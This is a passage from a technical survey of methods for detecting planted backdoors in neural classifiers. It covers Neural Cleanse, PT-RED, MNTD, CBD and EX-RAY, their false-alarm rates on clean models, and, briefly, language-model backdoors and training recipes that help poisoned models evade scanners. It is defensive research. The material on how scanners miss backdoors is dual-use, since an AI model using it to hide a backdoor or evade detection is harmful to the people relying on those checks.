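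The training did not eliminate false alarms, and there is no sign that it helped with filters. The share of clean models flagged in the filter search rose from 53% to 66%, although ABS's filter settings had also changed. This is roughly what one would expect, since the training covered only small changes to each pixel and a filter can change every pixel considerably.

The analysis of misjudged models suggests the opposite. Their share rose from 3% in round 2 to 8% in round 3, but with only 2 and 11 such models, the difference could easily be due to chance. For round 4, Reese and colleagues compared the six misjudged models with random groups of clean models from the same round, checking one training setting at a time. Only one setting, the largest pixel change allowed in adversarial training, was unusual enough to pass their 95% threshold. The misjudged models most often had the highest value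 for this setting.

Six models is a small sample, and checking many settings makes a chance finding likely. With 20 independent settings, the probability that at least one would pass a 95% threshold by chance is 64%. Reese and colleagues list stronger adversarial training as a general trend among misjudged models across the programme, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they add that the trend did not appear in every round.

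A separate analysis of the poisoned models in round 4 also linked adversarial training to scanner performance. The best scanner scored models with a medium number of training steps most accurately, but the effect was small.

Both findings could be true. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes all 1,008 models in the round 4 training set as adversarially trained, so the round 4 analysis compares stronger adversarial training with weaker, rather than with no adversarial training. Some adversarial training might remove many small natural triggers, while the strongest settings might produce clean models unlike the more typical ones a scanner was tuned on. Nobody has tested this explanation on the TrojAI models.

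Reese and colleagues found an association between adversarial training and the errors, but do not claim that the training caused them. Many clean models with equally strong adversarial training were not misjudged, and the models also differed in other ways. For scanners that search for patches, comparing rounds 2 and 3 gives better evidence because it uses the same scanner and size limit on hundreds of clean models. A more decisive test would be to train the same clean classifiers with several strengths of adversarial training, including none, and run one scanner with fixed settings on all of them.

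## Comparing classes within one model

Neural Cleanse compares the sizes of the triggers for a model's classes, so it doesn't need a fixed size limit like the one in ABS. This is convenient for a user who has only one model, but it works only if the clean classes have triggers of similar size.

### The anomaly index

Let s(t) be the mask size for class t and M the median of all the mask sizes. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median of the distances |s(t) − M|. The anomaly index of class t is

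|s(t) − M| / (1.4826·MAD)

The factor 1.4826 turns the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations and the factor is 1/0.6745. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median, since an unusually large trigger is no sign of a backdoor.

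Suppose a clean model has ten classes with mask sizes of 40, 60, 62, 65, 66, 68, 70, 71, 74 and 75. The median is 67. The distances from it, in ascending order, are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7, 8 and 27, so the MAD is 4.5 and the estimated standard deviation is about 6.7. The class at 40 has an index of 27/6.7, or about 4, so Neural Cleanse would report this clean model as poisoned.

With the mean and standard deviation, the same class would be only 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, because the 40 inflates the standard deviation to about 10. A single extreme value barely changes the median or the MAD, so a real target is easier to spot with them, but so is a clean class that happens to be different.

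The index also doesn't measure whether a trigger is small in absolute terms. In this example, the trigger sizes for the other nine classes are so similar that the rule would flag any size below about 54, four-fifths of the median. If the sizes varied more, with a standard deviation of 20, the class at 40 would have an index of only about 1.4.

Wang and colleagues write that a class with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be an outlier, and that a model with a class index above 3 is more than 99.7% likely to be infected. But these percentages are the shares of a normal distribution that lie within two and three standard deviations of the mean. They are not the probability that someone planted a trigger, which also depends on how common backdoors are and how often clean classes have small triggers.

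### Many classes, and sizes that are not normal

In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. If the mask sizes were independent and normal with a known spread, a clean model with 10 classes would have a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. With 43 classes the chance would be 63%, and with 1,000 it would be nearly 100%, with about 23 flagged classes on average. But the scanner has to estimate the spread, and the error in an estimate from ten values would make false alarms more frequent.

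Real mask sizes are not normally distributed, however. They can't fall below zero, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the distribution is asymmetric. If most classes have moderate mask sizes and some have very large ones, few classes will be far below the median. When the estimated standard deviation is more than half the median, even a trigger of size zero has an index below 2, so the rule cannot flag anything. If the distribution instead has a long tail towards small sizes, clean classes will often cross the cut-off.

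The label-level results in *Neural Cleanse* show that the number of false alarms is hard to predict. The cut-off alone could account for the 23 in the paper's poisoned 1,283-class face model, since it would flag about 29 classes if trigger sizes were independent and normally distributed. Wang and colleagues attribute the 23 to real vulnerability.

That explanation fails for the clean version of the same model, where no class had an index above 2. Either the backdoor also made some benign classes easier to reach, or the sizes in the clean model had a different distribution. A search that used less computation, running in full only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones, flagged 9 benign classes in the poisoned model instead of 23. The other five poisoned models produced only one label-level false positive, in a face model with 2,622 classes.

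### Classes that are easy to recognise

The comparison also assumes that clean classes need triggers of similar size. This fails when one class has a compact feature that appears in nearly all of its training pictures and in no other class. The model can then rely on that feature, and a small patch that imitates it may be enough to make the model predict that class. A class of birds, with many species photographed from many angles, has no compact feature for a patch to imitate.

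Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, detect backdoors by relying on the fact that a planted trigger looks the same in every poisoned training picture, while a class's own features normally vary. They concede that a clean class's features can sometimes be just as uniform, which creates an "intrinsic" backdoor that is hard to distinguish from a planted one. They call ruling out such cases an open problem.

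Yang and colleagues use a simplified classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of features, to show how a benign class can look as suspicious as the target class. The highest score that an input of fixed length can reach is the length of the class's weight vector. A class with strong features has a long vector even in a clean model. For the target class, the planted trigger adds a component at right angles to the class's ordinary features. If the ordinary component has length 3 and the trigger's component has length 4, the whole vector has length 5. A benign class whose own features give it a length of 5 looks just as suspicious. Yang and colleagues therefore suppress each class's own features during the search.

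Suppose someone plants a backdoor in the ten-class example, and the sizes become 20 for the target, 40 for the benign, easily recognised class, and 60, 62, 65, 66, 68, 70, 71 and 74 for the others. The target has an index of 6.1 and the benign class has an index of 3.4, so the scanner flags both. If the attacker uses a larger trigger and the target's size is 55, the target's index is only 1.4, while the benign class's is still 3.4. The scanner then flags only the benign class, as it would have done without the backdoor.

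Classes can also differ because some have more training pictures than others. *MM-BD* describes a scanner that compares how confidently a model can be made to predict each class. To test it on clean models, Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on 1,000 pictures of every class except trucks, which had more. The scanner still worked with a moderate surplus of trucks, but it reported clean models as poisoned when the surplus was large. The researchers suggest that uneven class sizes may also explain some of the scanner's false alarms on German traffic signs.

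### Models with many targets

Neural Cleanse also assumes that most classes are not targets. When Wang and colleagues planted separate triggers for several classes of traffic sign, the scanner had great difficulty once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. The searches still recovered the triggers, and all the targets had smaller triggers than the benign classes, but the difference was no longer large enough to make the targets outliers. In an all-to-all attack, every class is a target, so no benign classes are left for comparison.

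If all the classes in a clean model have equally small natural triggers, none of them is an outlier and Neural Cleanse flags nothing. A model that passes the scan can therefore still be easy to fool.

### P-values that allow for the number of classes

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no backdoor. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, calculate one for the most suspicious trigger in the whole model. Their scanner looks for faint changes added to the pixels instead of patches, and works as follows for a model with K classes:

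1. For every pair of victim and target class, search for a small change that sends at least 80% of the victim's pictures to the target. Ten classes give 90 pairs.
2. Take the reciprocal of each change's size, so that the smallest change has the largest value.
3. Set aside the K − 1 largest reciprocals, since a single target class could account for that many. Fit a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values and has a long upper tail, to the rest. The fit takes into account that these are only the lower part of the data.
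4. Let G be the fitted probability that a reciprocal from a clean pair is no larger than the largest one observed. Calculate p = 1 − G^(K(K−1)), and report a backdoor if p is below 0.05.

The exponent corrects for the number of pairs. If only one clean pair in a thousand would have such a large reciprocal, G is 0.999. Among 90 independent clean pairs, the chance that at least one has a reciprocal that large is 8.6%, so the scanner reports nothing.

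This method does not assume that sizes are normally distributed, and it corrects for multiple comparisons. It still assumes that clean pairs are alike and that there is at most one target class, so it would still wrongly flag the invented clean model. Fitting a gamma distribution to the reciprocals of the nine larger sizes and applying the same kind of correction gives the class with size 40 a p-value far below one in a million.

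In a variant for users who have the training data, *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) computes a p-value for each class and corrects the smallest one to 1 − (1 − p_min)^K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, a smallest p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.096, which is no longer below 0.05. The method flagged one of 12 clean networks.

In 2019 experiments by Xiang and colleagues, their scanner flagged none of 25 clean CIFAR-10 models, while four versions of Neural Cleanse each flagged between one and seven. The scanner did less well in later studies, which tested it under the name PT-RED. The table gives the share of clean models that each scanner flagged, and the share that Neural Cleanse would be expected to flag if trigger sizes were independent and normally distributed.

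| Study | Pictures | Classes | Implied rate | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21% | 4–28% | 0% |
| Wang, Xiang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21% | 43% | 23% |
| Wang, Xiang and colleagues | German traffic signs | 43 | 63% | 33% | 33% |
| Wang, Xiang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 90% | 47% | 10% |
| Wang, Xiang and colleagues | TinyImageNet | 200 | 99% | 70% | 0% |
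| Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21% | 28% | 38% |
| Yang and colleagues | German traffic signs | 43 | 63% | 38% | 58% |
| Yang and colleagues | Part of TinyImageNet | 40 | 60% | 90% | 0% |

These samples are small, with 10 to 30 clean models each, and Wang, Xiang and colleagues adjusted some of the older scanners' thresholds to improve their results. Even so, the number of classes clearly doesn't determine the false-alarm rate. Neural Cleanse flagged 38% of Yang and colleagues' traffic-sign models and 90% of their TinyImageNet models, although the two sets have almost the same number of classes. Differences between the classes are a more likely cause, but the two sets of models also had different network designs.

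PT-RED should flag about 5% of clean models if its assumptions hold, but the rate it achieves ranges from 0% to 58%. The zeros for TinyImageNet are weak evidence that it works well there, because it also missed all ten poisoned models in Wang, Xiang and colleagues' test. The high rates may arise partly because the pairs are not independent. In a ten-class model, nine pairs share each target, so an easily recognised class can have small changes for all nine. Step 3 then removes those nine pairs from the comparison group, which makes the class stand out as a real target would. But keeping them in would hide real backdoors. When Xiang and colleagues fitted the distribution to all 90 pairs, they detected only about half of the poisoned models.

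*MM-BD* applies a similar test with one value per class, so a ten-class model leaves only nine values for estimating the distribution. At a threshold of 0.05, the scanner flagged 11.3% of clean CIFAR-10 models. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 removed these false alarms but reduced the detection rate from 91.3% to 82.3%.

The p-value measures how unusual a class is, whatever the reason, so even a very small one doesn't prove tampering. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained one model on clean data with an extra loss term that rewarded extreme confidence in a single class. Its p-value was about 10⁻¹¹, smaller than the 3 × 10⁻⁷ they obtained for a model with a real backdoor. An honest developer would be unlikely to train a model this way.

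### Testing each class on its own

The anomaly index is useless with only two classes, because the median lies halfway between the two sizes and both classes always have an index of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. Neural Cleanse could never flag a model that only distinguishes healthy from diseased tissue, for example.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, solve this problem with a measure that doesn't require comparing classes. They search for the smallest change to a clean picture that flips the model's prediction, then apply the same change to other pictures from the same class. In a clean model, the change should be specific to the first picture and flip few of the others. In a poisoned model, the search tends to find the planted trigger, which flips most of them.

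Formally, let T(x) be the set of pictures of the same class that at least one nearly smallest change for picture x also flips. The expected transferability of the class is

ET = E[P(Y ∈ T(X) | X)]

where X and Y are two random pictures of the class. The scanner estimates it from about 20 pictures, repeating the search from random starting points because each picture may have several nearly smallest changes. If ET is above ½, the scanner reports the other class as a backdoor's target.

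The threshold of ½ comes from a short calculation. Let P_both be the probability that each picture has a change that flips the other, and P_neither the probability that neither does. The probabilities of a transfer from X to Y and from Y to X are both ET, and their sum counts the cases with transfer in both directions twice. So 2·ET = (1 − P_neither) + P_both, or

ET = ½ + ½·(P_both − P_neither)

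ET is therefore above ½ exactly when transfer in both directions is more common than no transfer at all. Xiang and colleagues argue that clean models fall below ½ because a change that flips many pictures usually has to be much larger than one that flips a single picture. They checked this on 50 pairs of pictures for each of six clean models. For most pairs, the change needed to flip both pictures together was larger than the change needed to flip either one separately.

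This approach doesn't assume that trigger sizes are normally distributed, that classes are alike or that only a few classes are targets, and it doesn't need to learn a threshold from other models. Trigger sizes could separate targets from benign classes within one dataset, but the right cut-off depended on factors such as image size. This approach's cut-off of ½ worked reasonably well on all six datasets.

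The remaining assumption is that small changes rarely transfer between pictures in a clean model, and some natural triggers violate it. If two classes differ only in a small symbol, like the blue octagonal signs described earlier, a patch that changes the symbol in one picture may well change it in most others. Xiang and colleagues tested 145 clean two-class models and had no false alarms when they searched for faint changes to the pixels, but 14 when they searched for patches. They detected 136 of 145 poisoned models by searching for faint changes and 103 of 105 by searching for patches.

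The method can also handle more than two classes by treating all classes except the suspected target as one. In the main test of this extension, the highest ET across three clean models was 0.27, well below ½. But the threshold stays the same however many classes the scanner tests, so even a small risk of error for each class could add up to frequent false alarms in a model with hundreds of classes. Three clean models are too few to measure that risk, and only one of them had as many as 100 classes.

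## Setting thresholds with clean reference models

To interpret a scanner's score, the user needs to know what scores clean models get. The methods in the previous section rely on assumptions about these scores, such as a normal distribution of trigger sizes. The user can instead measure them by running the scanner on reference models, which are known to be clean, and raise an alarm only if the suspect model scores higher than nearly all the reference models. If ordinary training often produces small natural triggers, the reference models should have them too, and the threshold will then allow for them.

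### Ranking a model among clean ones

The simplest threshold is a fixed quantile, such as the score that 95% of the reference models fall below. This works well with hundreds of reference models, but with 20, the threshold depends almost entirely on the one or two highest scores, so a different set of 20 could give a very different threshold.

A conformal p-value takes the number of reference models into account. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the standard formula, which for high scores is

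p = (1 + r)/(N + 1)

Here N is the number of reference models and r is how many of them score at least as high as the suspect. If 2 of 99 reference models do, p is 0.03. If the suspect is clean and comes from the same population as the reference models, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 models, so the chance that p is 0.05 or less is at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores. The smallest possible p is 1/(N + 1), so a user needs at least 19 reference models before p can reach 0.05.

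The 5% false-positive rate is an average over all the reference sets a user might have drawn. A user normally has one set, and if its scores happen to be low, the rate will be above 5% for every model scanned with it. Bates and colleagues found in experiments that this can affect a large fraction of users.

A small p-value doesn't prove tampering here either, because an unusual network design or training method could also make a clean model differ from the reference models.

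### Classifiers trained on clean and poisoned models

Clean models show how much scores normally vary, but not which differences indicate a backdoor. Some researchers therefore train a meta-classifier on many clean and many poisoned models. It takes a whole model as input and predicts whether that model has a backdoor.

In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020) fed a model up to ten artificial test images, joined the class scores into one list, and used a simple classifier on that list to judge whether the model was poisoned. They trained the images and the classifier together to make these judgments as accurate as possible. For each dataset, they trained between 1,000 and 4,000 models, half of them poisoned, and they tested the method on models with triggers that were not used in its training.

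The best area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 1.00 for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, 0.96 for German traffic signs and 0.94 for TinyImageNet. Kolouri and colleagues think each test image becomes a collection of many possible triggers, so a poisoned network is likely to respond to it. A clean network with natural triggers might respond too, but the classifier was trained on clean networks and can learn to discount responses common among them.

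Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) works in a similar way but assumes the user has little data. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, gave the user 2% of a dataset's training examples and the attacker 50%. The user trains stand-ins called shadow models on that 2%, of which 2,048 are clean and 2,048 are poisoned with randomly chosen triggers. The average AUC was about 0.97 across image, speech, text and electricity-meter data. Preparing the detector for handwritten digits took about 14 hours on one GPU, and each scan then took under three milliseconds.

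Xu and colleagues also trained a version on clean shadow models alone. Its AUC was 0.64 for CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers, compared with 0.92 for the full version, and on some tasks it did no better than guessing. They leave the explanation to future work, but one plausible reason is that the clean models under inspection were trained on 25 times as much data as the shadow models, so they may have differed from the shadow models as much as the poisoned ones did.

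Neither study's AUC figures give a false-positive rate. Suppose that 10% of clean models score above every poisoned model and the rest score below every poisoned model. The AUC is 0.9, but the scanner can't catch any backdoors without flagging at least 10% of clean models. If instead 10% of poisoned models score below every clean model and the rest score above every clean model, the AUC is again 0.9, but the scanner can catch 90% of backdoors with no false alarms. A user still has to choose a cut-off, which requires clean models. *CLIP-Inspector*, whose scanner failed on one clean test case, recommends setting the cut-off with a small number of clean and poisoned models.

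### How CBD scores a model

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) present CBD, a certified backdoor detector that combines conformal p-values with clean shadow models. It needs no poisoned models and has mathematical guarantees about which backdoors it will catch and about its false-positive rate.

CBD does not search for a trigger. It measures what happens to the model's answers when random noise is added to ordinary pictures. For a model with K classes, the calculation has three steps:

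1. Choose one picture from each class that the model classifies correctly.
2. Make 1,024 noisy copies of each picture, and record what share of the copies the model assigns to each class.
3. Average these shares over the K pictures, and take the largest average as the score.

If p_j(x_k) is the share of noisy copies of picture x_k that the model assigns to class j, the score is

s = max_j (1/K)·Σ_k p_j(x_k)

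Xiang and colleagues call this the local dominant probability. Suppose a model has four classes, with one picture from each, and its answers never change under noise. Each class then gets an average share of 25%, so the score is 0.25, the lowest possible. If the model instead has a backdoor targeting class 4, and 30% of the noisy copies of each of the other three pictures are classified as class 4, the average share for that class is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 1)/4, and the score rises to 0.475.

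The noise can have this effect because an effective trigger usually keeps working when the picture is slightly blurred or noisy. The model must then assign a region of pictures around each triggered picture to the target class. If the trigger changes the picture only a little, that region lies close to the original, and some noisy copies of the original will fall into it.

The guarantee of detection makes this precise. Let Δ be the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the K pictures, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Let π be the smallest share of noisy triggered pictures that still go to the target, σ the strength of the noise and S the score that sets off an alarm. CBD is certain to detect the backdoor if

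Δ < σ·(Φ⁻¹(1 − S) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. With σ = 1, S = 0.4 and π = 0.95, the limit is about 1.9. Turning a single pixel from black to white already changes the picture by about 1.7, on a scale where each colour runs from 0 to 1. The guarantee therefore suits faint patterns better than stickers. On traffic-sign models, it covered at most 15% of the attacks that used a patch of 2 by 2 pixels, although CBD detected up to 90% of them in practice.

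The proof holds whether or not someone planted the trigger. If a clean model has a natural trigger that is faint enough and survives noise well enough, the same inequality guarantees a false alarm. CBD's only protection against this is the threshold S, which will be higher if the reference models have similar triggers.

Clean models can have high scores. Xiang and colleagues trained 20 clean classifiers on SVHN, a ten-class set of house-number photographs. Their average score was 0.445, where the minimum is 0.1. A second group of 20, trained with 4,400 extra pictures of one class, averaged 0.429. Uneven class sizes had caused false alarms in *MM-BD*, but they made no clear difference here.

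### The adjusted p-value and the false-positive bound

The user trains N clean shadow models with the same network design as the suspect, using a small set of clean pictures, and calculates their scores. A few of these scores tend to be very high, which raises the threshold and lets backdoors through. CBD therefore has the option of treating the m highest scores as outliers. If c reference models score below the suspect, the adjusted p-value is

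q = 1 − (1 + min(c, N − m))/(N − m + 1)

CBD raises an alarm if q is at most α, usually 0.05. With m = 0, the formula reduces to r/(N + 1), which is smaller than the standard conformal p-value by 1/(N + 1). A suspect that scores higher than all the reference models then gets a p-value of zero, even if there are only ten reference models.

Let l be α(N − m + 1) rounded down to a whole number. A little algebra shows that CBD raises an alarm exactly when at most m + l reference models score as high as the suspect. In other words, the suspect must be among the m + l + 1 highest of all N + 1 models. If it is clean and comes from the same population as the reference models, the probability of this is

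(m + l + 1)/(N + 1)

This is again an average over reference sets. Xiang and colleagues also prove that the false-positive rate with one particular set is no more likely to exceed any given value than a number drawn from the distribution Beta(m + l + 1, N − m − l). The table gives this upper bound for α = 0.05.

| Reference models (N) | Scores discarded (m) | l | Distribution | Mean | Value exceeded by 1 set in 20 |
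|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | Beta(1, 10) | 9% | 26% |
| 100 | 0 | 5 | Beta(6, 95) | 6% | 10% |
| 100 | 20 | 4 | Beta(25, 76) | 25% | 32% |

With ten reference models, the false-alarm rate averages nearly double the nominal 5%, and an unlucky user could flag more than a quarter of clean models. The standard p-value avoids this only because it can never raise an alarm with so few reference models. With a hundred, the average rate is close to 5%, but discarding the 20 highest scores undoes this improvement. Adding more models doesn't help if the user keeps discarding a fifth of them, because the bound on the false-alarm rate then settles at 24%.

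Xiang and colleagues justify discarding high scores by arguing that the highest ones come from shadow models with too little training data, and that properly trained clean models rarely have them. The step needs justifying because all the reference models are clean, so a high score among them is evidence that clean models can score that high. They suggest choosing m with a rule based on the median absolute deviation, the same measure of spread as in the anomaly index. The rule would discard 16% of the scores for German traffic signs, 3% for SVHN, 1% for CIFAR-10 and 6% for TinyImageNet. For CIFAR-10 with 100 reference models, the mean of the bound would then be only about 7%.

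### False alarms in CBD's tests

In the main test, Xiang and colleagues scanned 50 clean models per dataset. CBD flagged none of them on German traffic signs or SVHN, 6% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on TinyImageNet. When scanning models poisoned with faint random patterns as triggers, it detected all of them on German traffic signs and SVHN, 98% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on TinyImageNet.

These are good results, particularly because the rates for the first three datasets come from discarding 20% of the reference scores, a setting where the bound allows an average rate of 25%. They are a little flattering, though, because the researchers report the combination of noise level and discarded share that guaranteed the most detections, which a user with one suspect model would have no way to identify. With only 50 models, a true false-positive rate of nearly 6% could also easily produce no false alarms.

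A second test used more familiar triggers, such as a small square patch, and a noise level chosen from the shadow models alone. It used 100 reference models for each dataset. The table shows how the results changed with the number of discarded scores.

| Scores discarded | Mean of the bound | Clean traffic-sign models flagged | Clean SVHN models flagged | Clean CIFAR-10 models flagged | Poisoned models detected, average |
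|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77.2% |
| 10 | 15% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 86.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 88.9% |

Neural Cleanse flagged 20%, 40% and 20% of the clean models in the same comparison and detected 67.8% of the poisoned ones. CBD without discarding flagged fewer clean models and detected more poisoned ones. Discarding 20 scores raised CBD's detection rate by a further 11.7 percentage points. This added no false alarms on two datasets but increased them considerably on CIFAR-10.

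The CIFAR-10 rate of 25% is much higher than the 6% in the main test, although a fifth of the scores were discarded in both. The cause is unclear, because the models in the second test were trained on the full training set instead of 40% of it, and the noise level may also have differed. The 25% rate is as high as the bound's average, so the reference models provided no visible safety margin on CIFAR-10.

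The comparison also included MNTD, with its cut-off set so that it flagged 5% of the clean models. It detected only 35.6% of the poisoned models on average. For two of the three trigger types, it detected none of the poisoned traffic-sign models. MNTD's own evaluation used different models and triggers, so a high AUC in one study may be a poor guide to detection at a low false-positive rate in another.

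### Reference models trained on less data

The false-positive bound holds only if, at every possible threshold, a reference model is at least as likely to exceed the threshold as a clean model of the kind under inspection. Otherwise, the threshold may be too low.

Xiang and colleagues argue that having less training data makes the boundaries between classes less accurate, which makes the model's outputs more lopsided under noise and so raises its score. They prove a version of this for a simple two-class case. In their direct comparison, the shadow models generally scored higher than the clean models under inspection on all four datasets.

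In another experiment, they trained 300 shadow models on traffic signs, repeatedly used some as references and scanned the others. The false-positive rates stayed within the bound. This confirms the mathematics but can't test the premise, because the reference and inspected models came from the same population.

If the shadow models perform too poorly, CBD flags too few backdoored models. With shadow models trained on only 100 pictures per class and 20 scores discarded, CBD flagged no clean models on any of the three datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it detected only 35% of the models with a square patch, down from 75%. Discarding 40 scores raised this to 60%, with 5% of clean models flagged. At that setting, the bound guarantees only that the average false-alarm rate is at most 44%, so it is a poor guide to the actual rate.

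Poor training happens to push CBD's score in the safe direction, but this need not hold for other scanners. A scanner that searches for small patches, for example, would need its own comparison between weak and well-trained clean models.

A small, separately collected dataset may also lack the shortcuts that cause natural triggers. For example, shadow models trained on ImageNet's validation set could not learn the carton watermark, because the carton pictures there lack it. A clean model trained on the full dataset could then score higher than all of them because it had learned this natural trigger. CBD's tests would not reveal this problem if the training and test pictures of each dataset share the same accidental patterns. A user who collects pictures independently has less reason to expect them to share those patterns with the model's training data.

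### Other architectures and training recipes

In CBD's experiments, the shadow models had the same network design and training settings as the models under inspection. A user can read the design from the model file, but the supplier may not disclose the training settings.

Meta-classifiers lose some accuracy on network architectures absent from their training. Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on networks that distinguish dogs from cats, each time leaving one of six architectures out of the detector's training. The AUC on the omitted architecture was between 0.81 and 0.90. Kolouri and colleagues also found some loss of sensitivity and advise training the detector on the same type of network it will scan. *ArcGen* (2025) explains that different architectures can produce very different outputs for the same test images, and proposes training the detector so that models with similar backdoor behaviour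 look alike to it, whatever their architecture.

Data from a related source can sometimes replace the original training data. When Xu and colleagues trained shadow models on postal digits instead of the standard handwritten digits, MNTD's AUC for patch triggers fell only from 0.998 to 0.988. The AUC fell further, from 0.92 to 0.83, when they replaced CIFAR-10 with similar classes from TinyImageNet.

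Changes in training seem to affect how well scanners work, even when the pictures are of the same kind. The TrojAI organisers ran the scanners from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from the other two rounds. Many scanners that did well on their own round did poorly on the others. The ARM-UCSD team's round 3 scanner worked well on round 3 models but badly on round 2 models. The main change between those rounds was the addition of adversarial training, so the scanner had probably become tuned to models trained that way.

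Some scanners generalised better. By round 4, the Purdue–Rutgers team had versions that also worked well on round 2 models and reasonably well on round 3 models. Reese and colleagues see this as progress towards the programme's goal of general detectors, though by then the team had seen training models from all three rounds.

The organisers also checked whether scanners had overfitted to their training models. Three early round 4 entries from the Purdue–Rutgers team did very well on the published training models but poorly on two hidden sets. The team's next entry did worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones, which suggests that the team had reduced the overfitting. For the early entries, a threshold chosen on the training models would have been misleading. The organisers scored entries with cross-entropy, which penalises missed backdoors as well as false alarms, so the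 results don't show how much of the poor performance on the hidden sets came from flagging clean models.

Language models provide more direct evidence of false alarms. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) set a threshold at the highest score among held-out clean models and flagged two of six other clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size, Khilar flagged none of the six.

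An attacker can also deliberately choose an unusual training recipe. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) reports that training poisoned models more gently or more aggressively than usual made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 settings. Adding many recipes to the reference set would make false alarms less likely, but it could also widen the range of normal scores and make such an attacker's model more likely to pass the scan.

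### Why not use the reference models instead?

Someone who can train good clean models for a task could use one of them instead of the suspect model. Xiang and colleagues raise this objection, so they assume that the user has no accurate clean model. They substitute shadow models trained on only 5,000 pictures for three of the datasets and 10,000 for TinyImageNet. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, clean CIFAR-10 shadow models had an accuracy of about 39%, compared with 61% for the clean models under inspection.

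The suspect model is worth scanning because it is better than anything the user could train, but the comparison is most reliable when the reference models are just as good. CBD partly avoids this problem because its weaker reference models tend to have higher scores, but the problem remains for methods that need the reference models to closely resemble the suspect model.

The objection has less force for an organisation that scans models for other people, such as the model marketplace operator Xu and colleagues mention, who might check every model in the store. Such an operator could reuse the reference models for many scans, and can't replace a customer's chosen model with its own. Training the reference models takes a modest amount of time when the pictures are small. On one GPU, Xiang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 shadow model in 31 seconds, so 100 of them would take less than an hour.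 A TinyImageNet model took 41 minutes, so the 50 they used would take about 34 hours. Modern image models are far larger, and most buyers couldn't train dozens of them for a single scan.

Downloading reference models takes less compute than training them, but some of them may be poisoned. The usual theory of conformal p-values assumes that the reference set contains no outliers. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) examines how these p-values behave when it contains hidden ones. For a backdoor scanner, a few poisoned reference models with high scores would raise the threshold and hide similar backdoors in the suspect model. Discarding the highest scores therefore makes more sense here than in CBD's setting, but if the downloaded models are all clean, it increases false alarms, as it does in CBD.

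## Testing whether a trigger is made of the target class's own features

A threshold on trigger size or model score cannot separate a natural trigger from a planted one if both have the same value. EX-RAY, the filter Liu and colleagues used to screen ABS's results, instead examines a trigger's effect inside the network. It classifies the trigger as natural if it consists of features that already separate the victim class from the target class, and as planted if it relies on other features.

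Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, a later version of the same work, argue that a backdoor attack causes misclassification through features foreign to the target class. For example, a yellow square might make a network classify an image as a speed-limit sign, even though speed-limit signs don't have yellow squares. But if a patch showing a junco's beak makes the network classify a hummingbird as a junco, the network is only using what it has learned about juncos.

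### Finding the features that separate two classes

EX-RAY compares features inside the network because comparing pictures pixel by pixel is meaningless when the same feature can appear at different positions. It splits the network at one layer, usually the second-to-last convolutional layer. The first part, g, turns a picture into feature maps, each recording where and how strongly one feature appears. The second part, h, turns the feature maps into a class, so the whole network is F(x) = h(g(x)). Liu and colleagues also call each feature map a neuron.

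EX-RAY then looks for a mask M, which here selects neurons instead of pixels. Let x_v be a picture of the victim class V and x_t a picture of the target class T. The mask has to meet two conditions:

h((1 − M)·g(x_v) + M·g(x_t)) = T

h((1 − M)·g(x_t) + M·g(x_v)) = V

Under the first condition, replacing the victim picture's values at the selected neurons with the target picture's changes the network's output to T. Under the second, replacing the target picture's values at the same neurons with the victim's changes the output to V. A mask value of 1 replaces a neuron's value completely, 0 leaves it unchanged, and anything in between blends the two pictures' values.

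Swapping every neuron would always meet both conditions, so EX-RAY looks for the mask with the smallest sum. *BAN* (2024) reports that a related method for separating backdoor features from benign ones put no limit on the size of its mask, so the search tended towards a mask full of ones, which does not separate the two.

The search starts with every neuron selected and minimises

sum(M) + w₁·ℓ₁ + w₂·ℓ₂

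where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the classification losses for the two conditions. Each weight w is large while its loss is above a threshold and small once the loss falls below it. The search therefore shrinks the mask only while both swaps work. To find differences between classes rather than between two particular pictures, EX-RAY fits one mask to many pairs. With ten pictures of each class there are 100 possible pairs, but it saves time by matching the pictures at random into ten.

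### Comparing the trigger with the class

Once ABS has found a trigger that sends V to T, EX-RAY does the following:

1. Find the mask M₁ between clean pictures of V and clean pictures of T. This represents the natural differences between the classes.
2. Find the mask M₂ between clean pictures of V and the same pictures with the trigger. This represents the features of the trigger.
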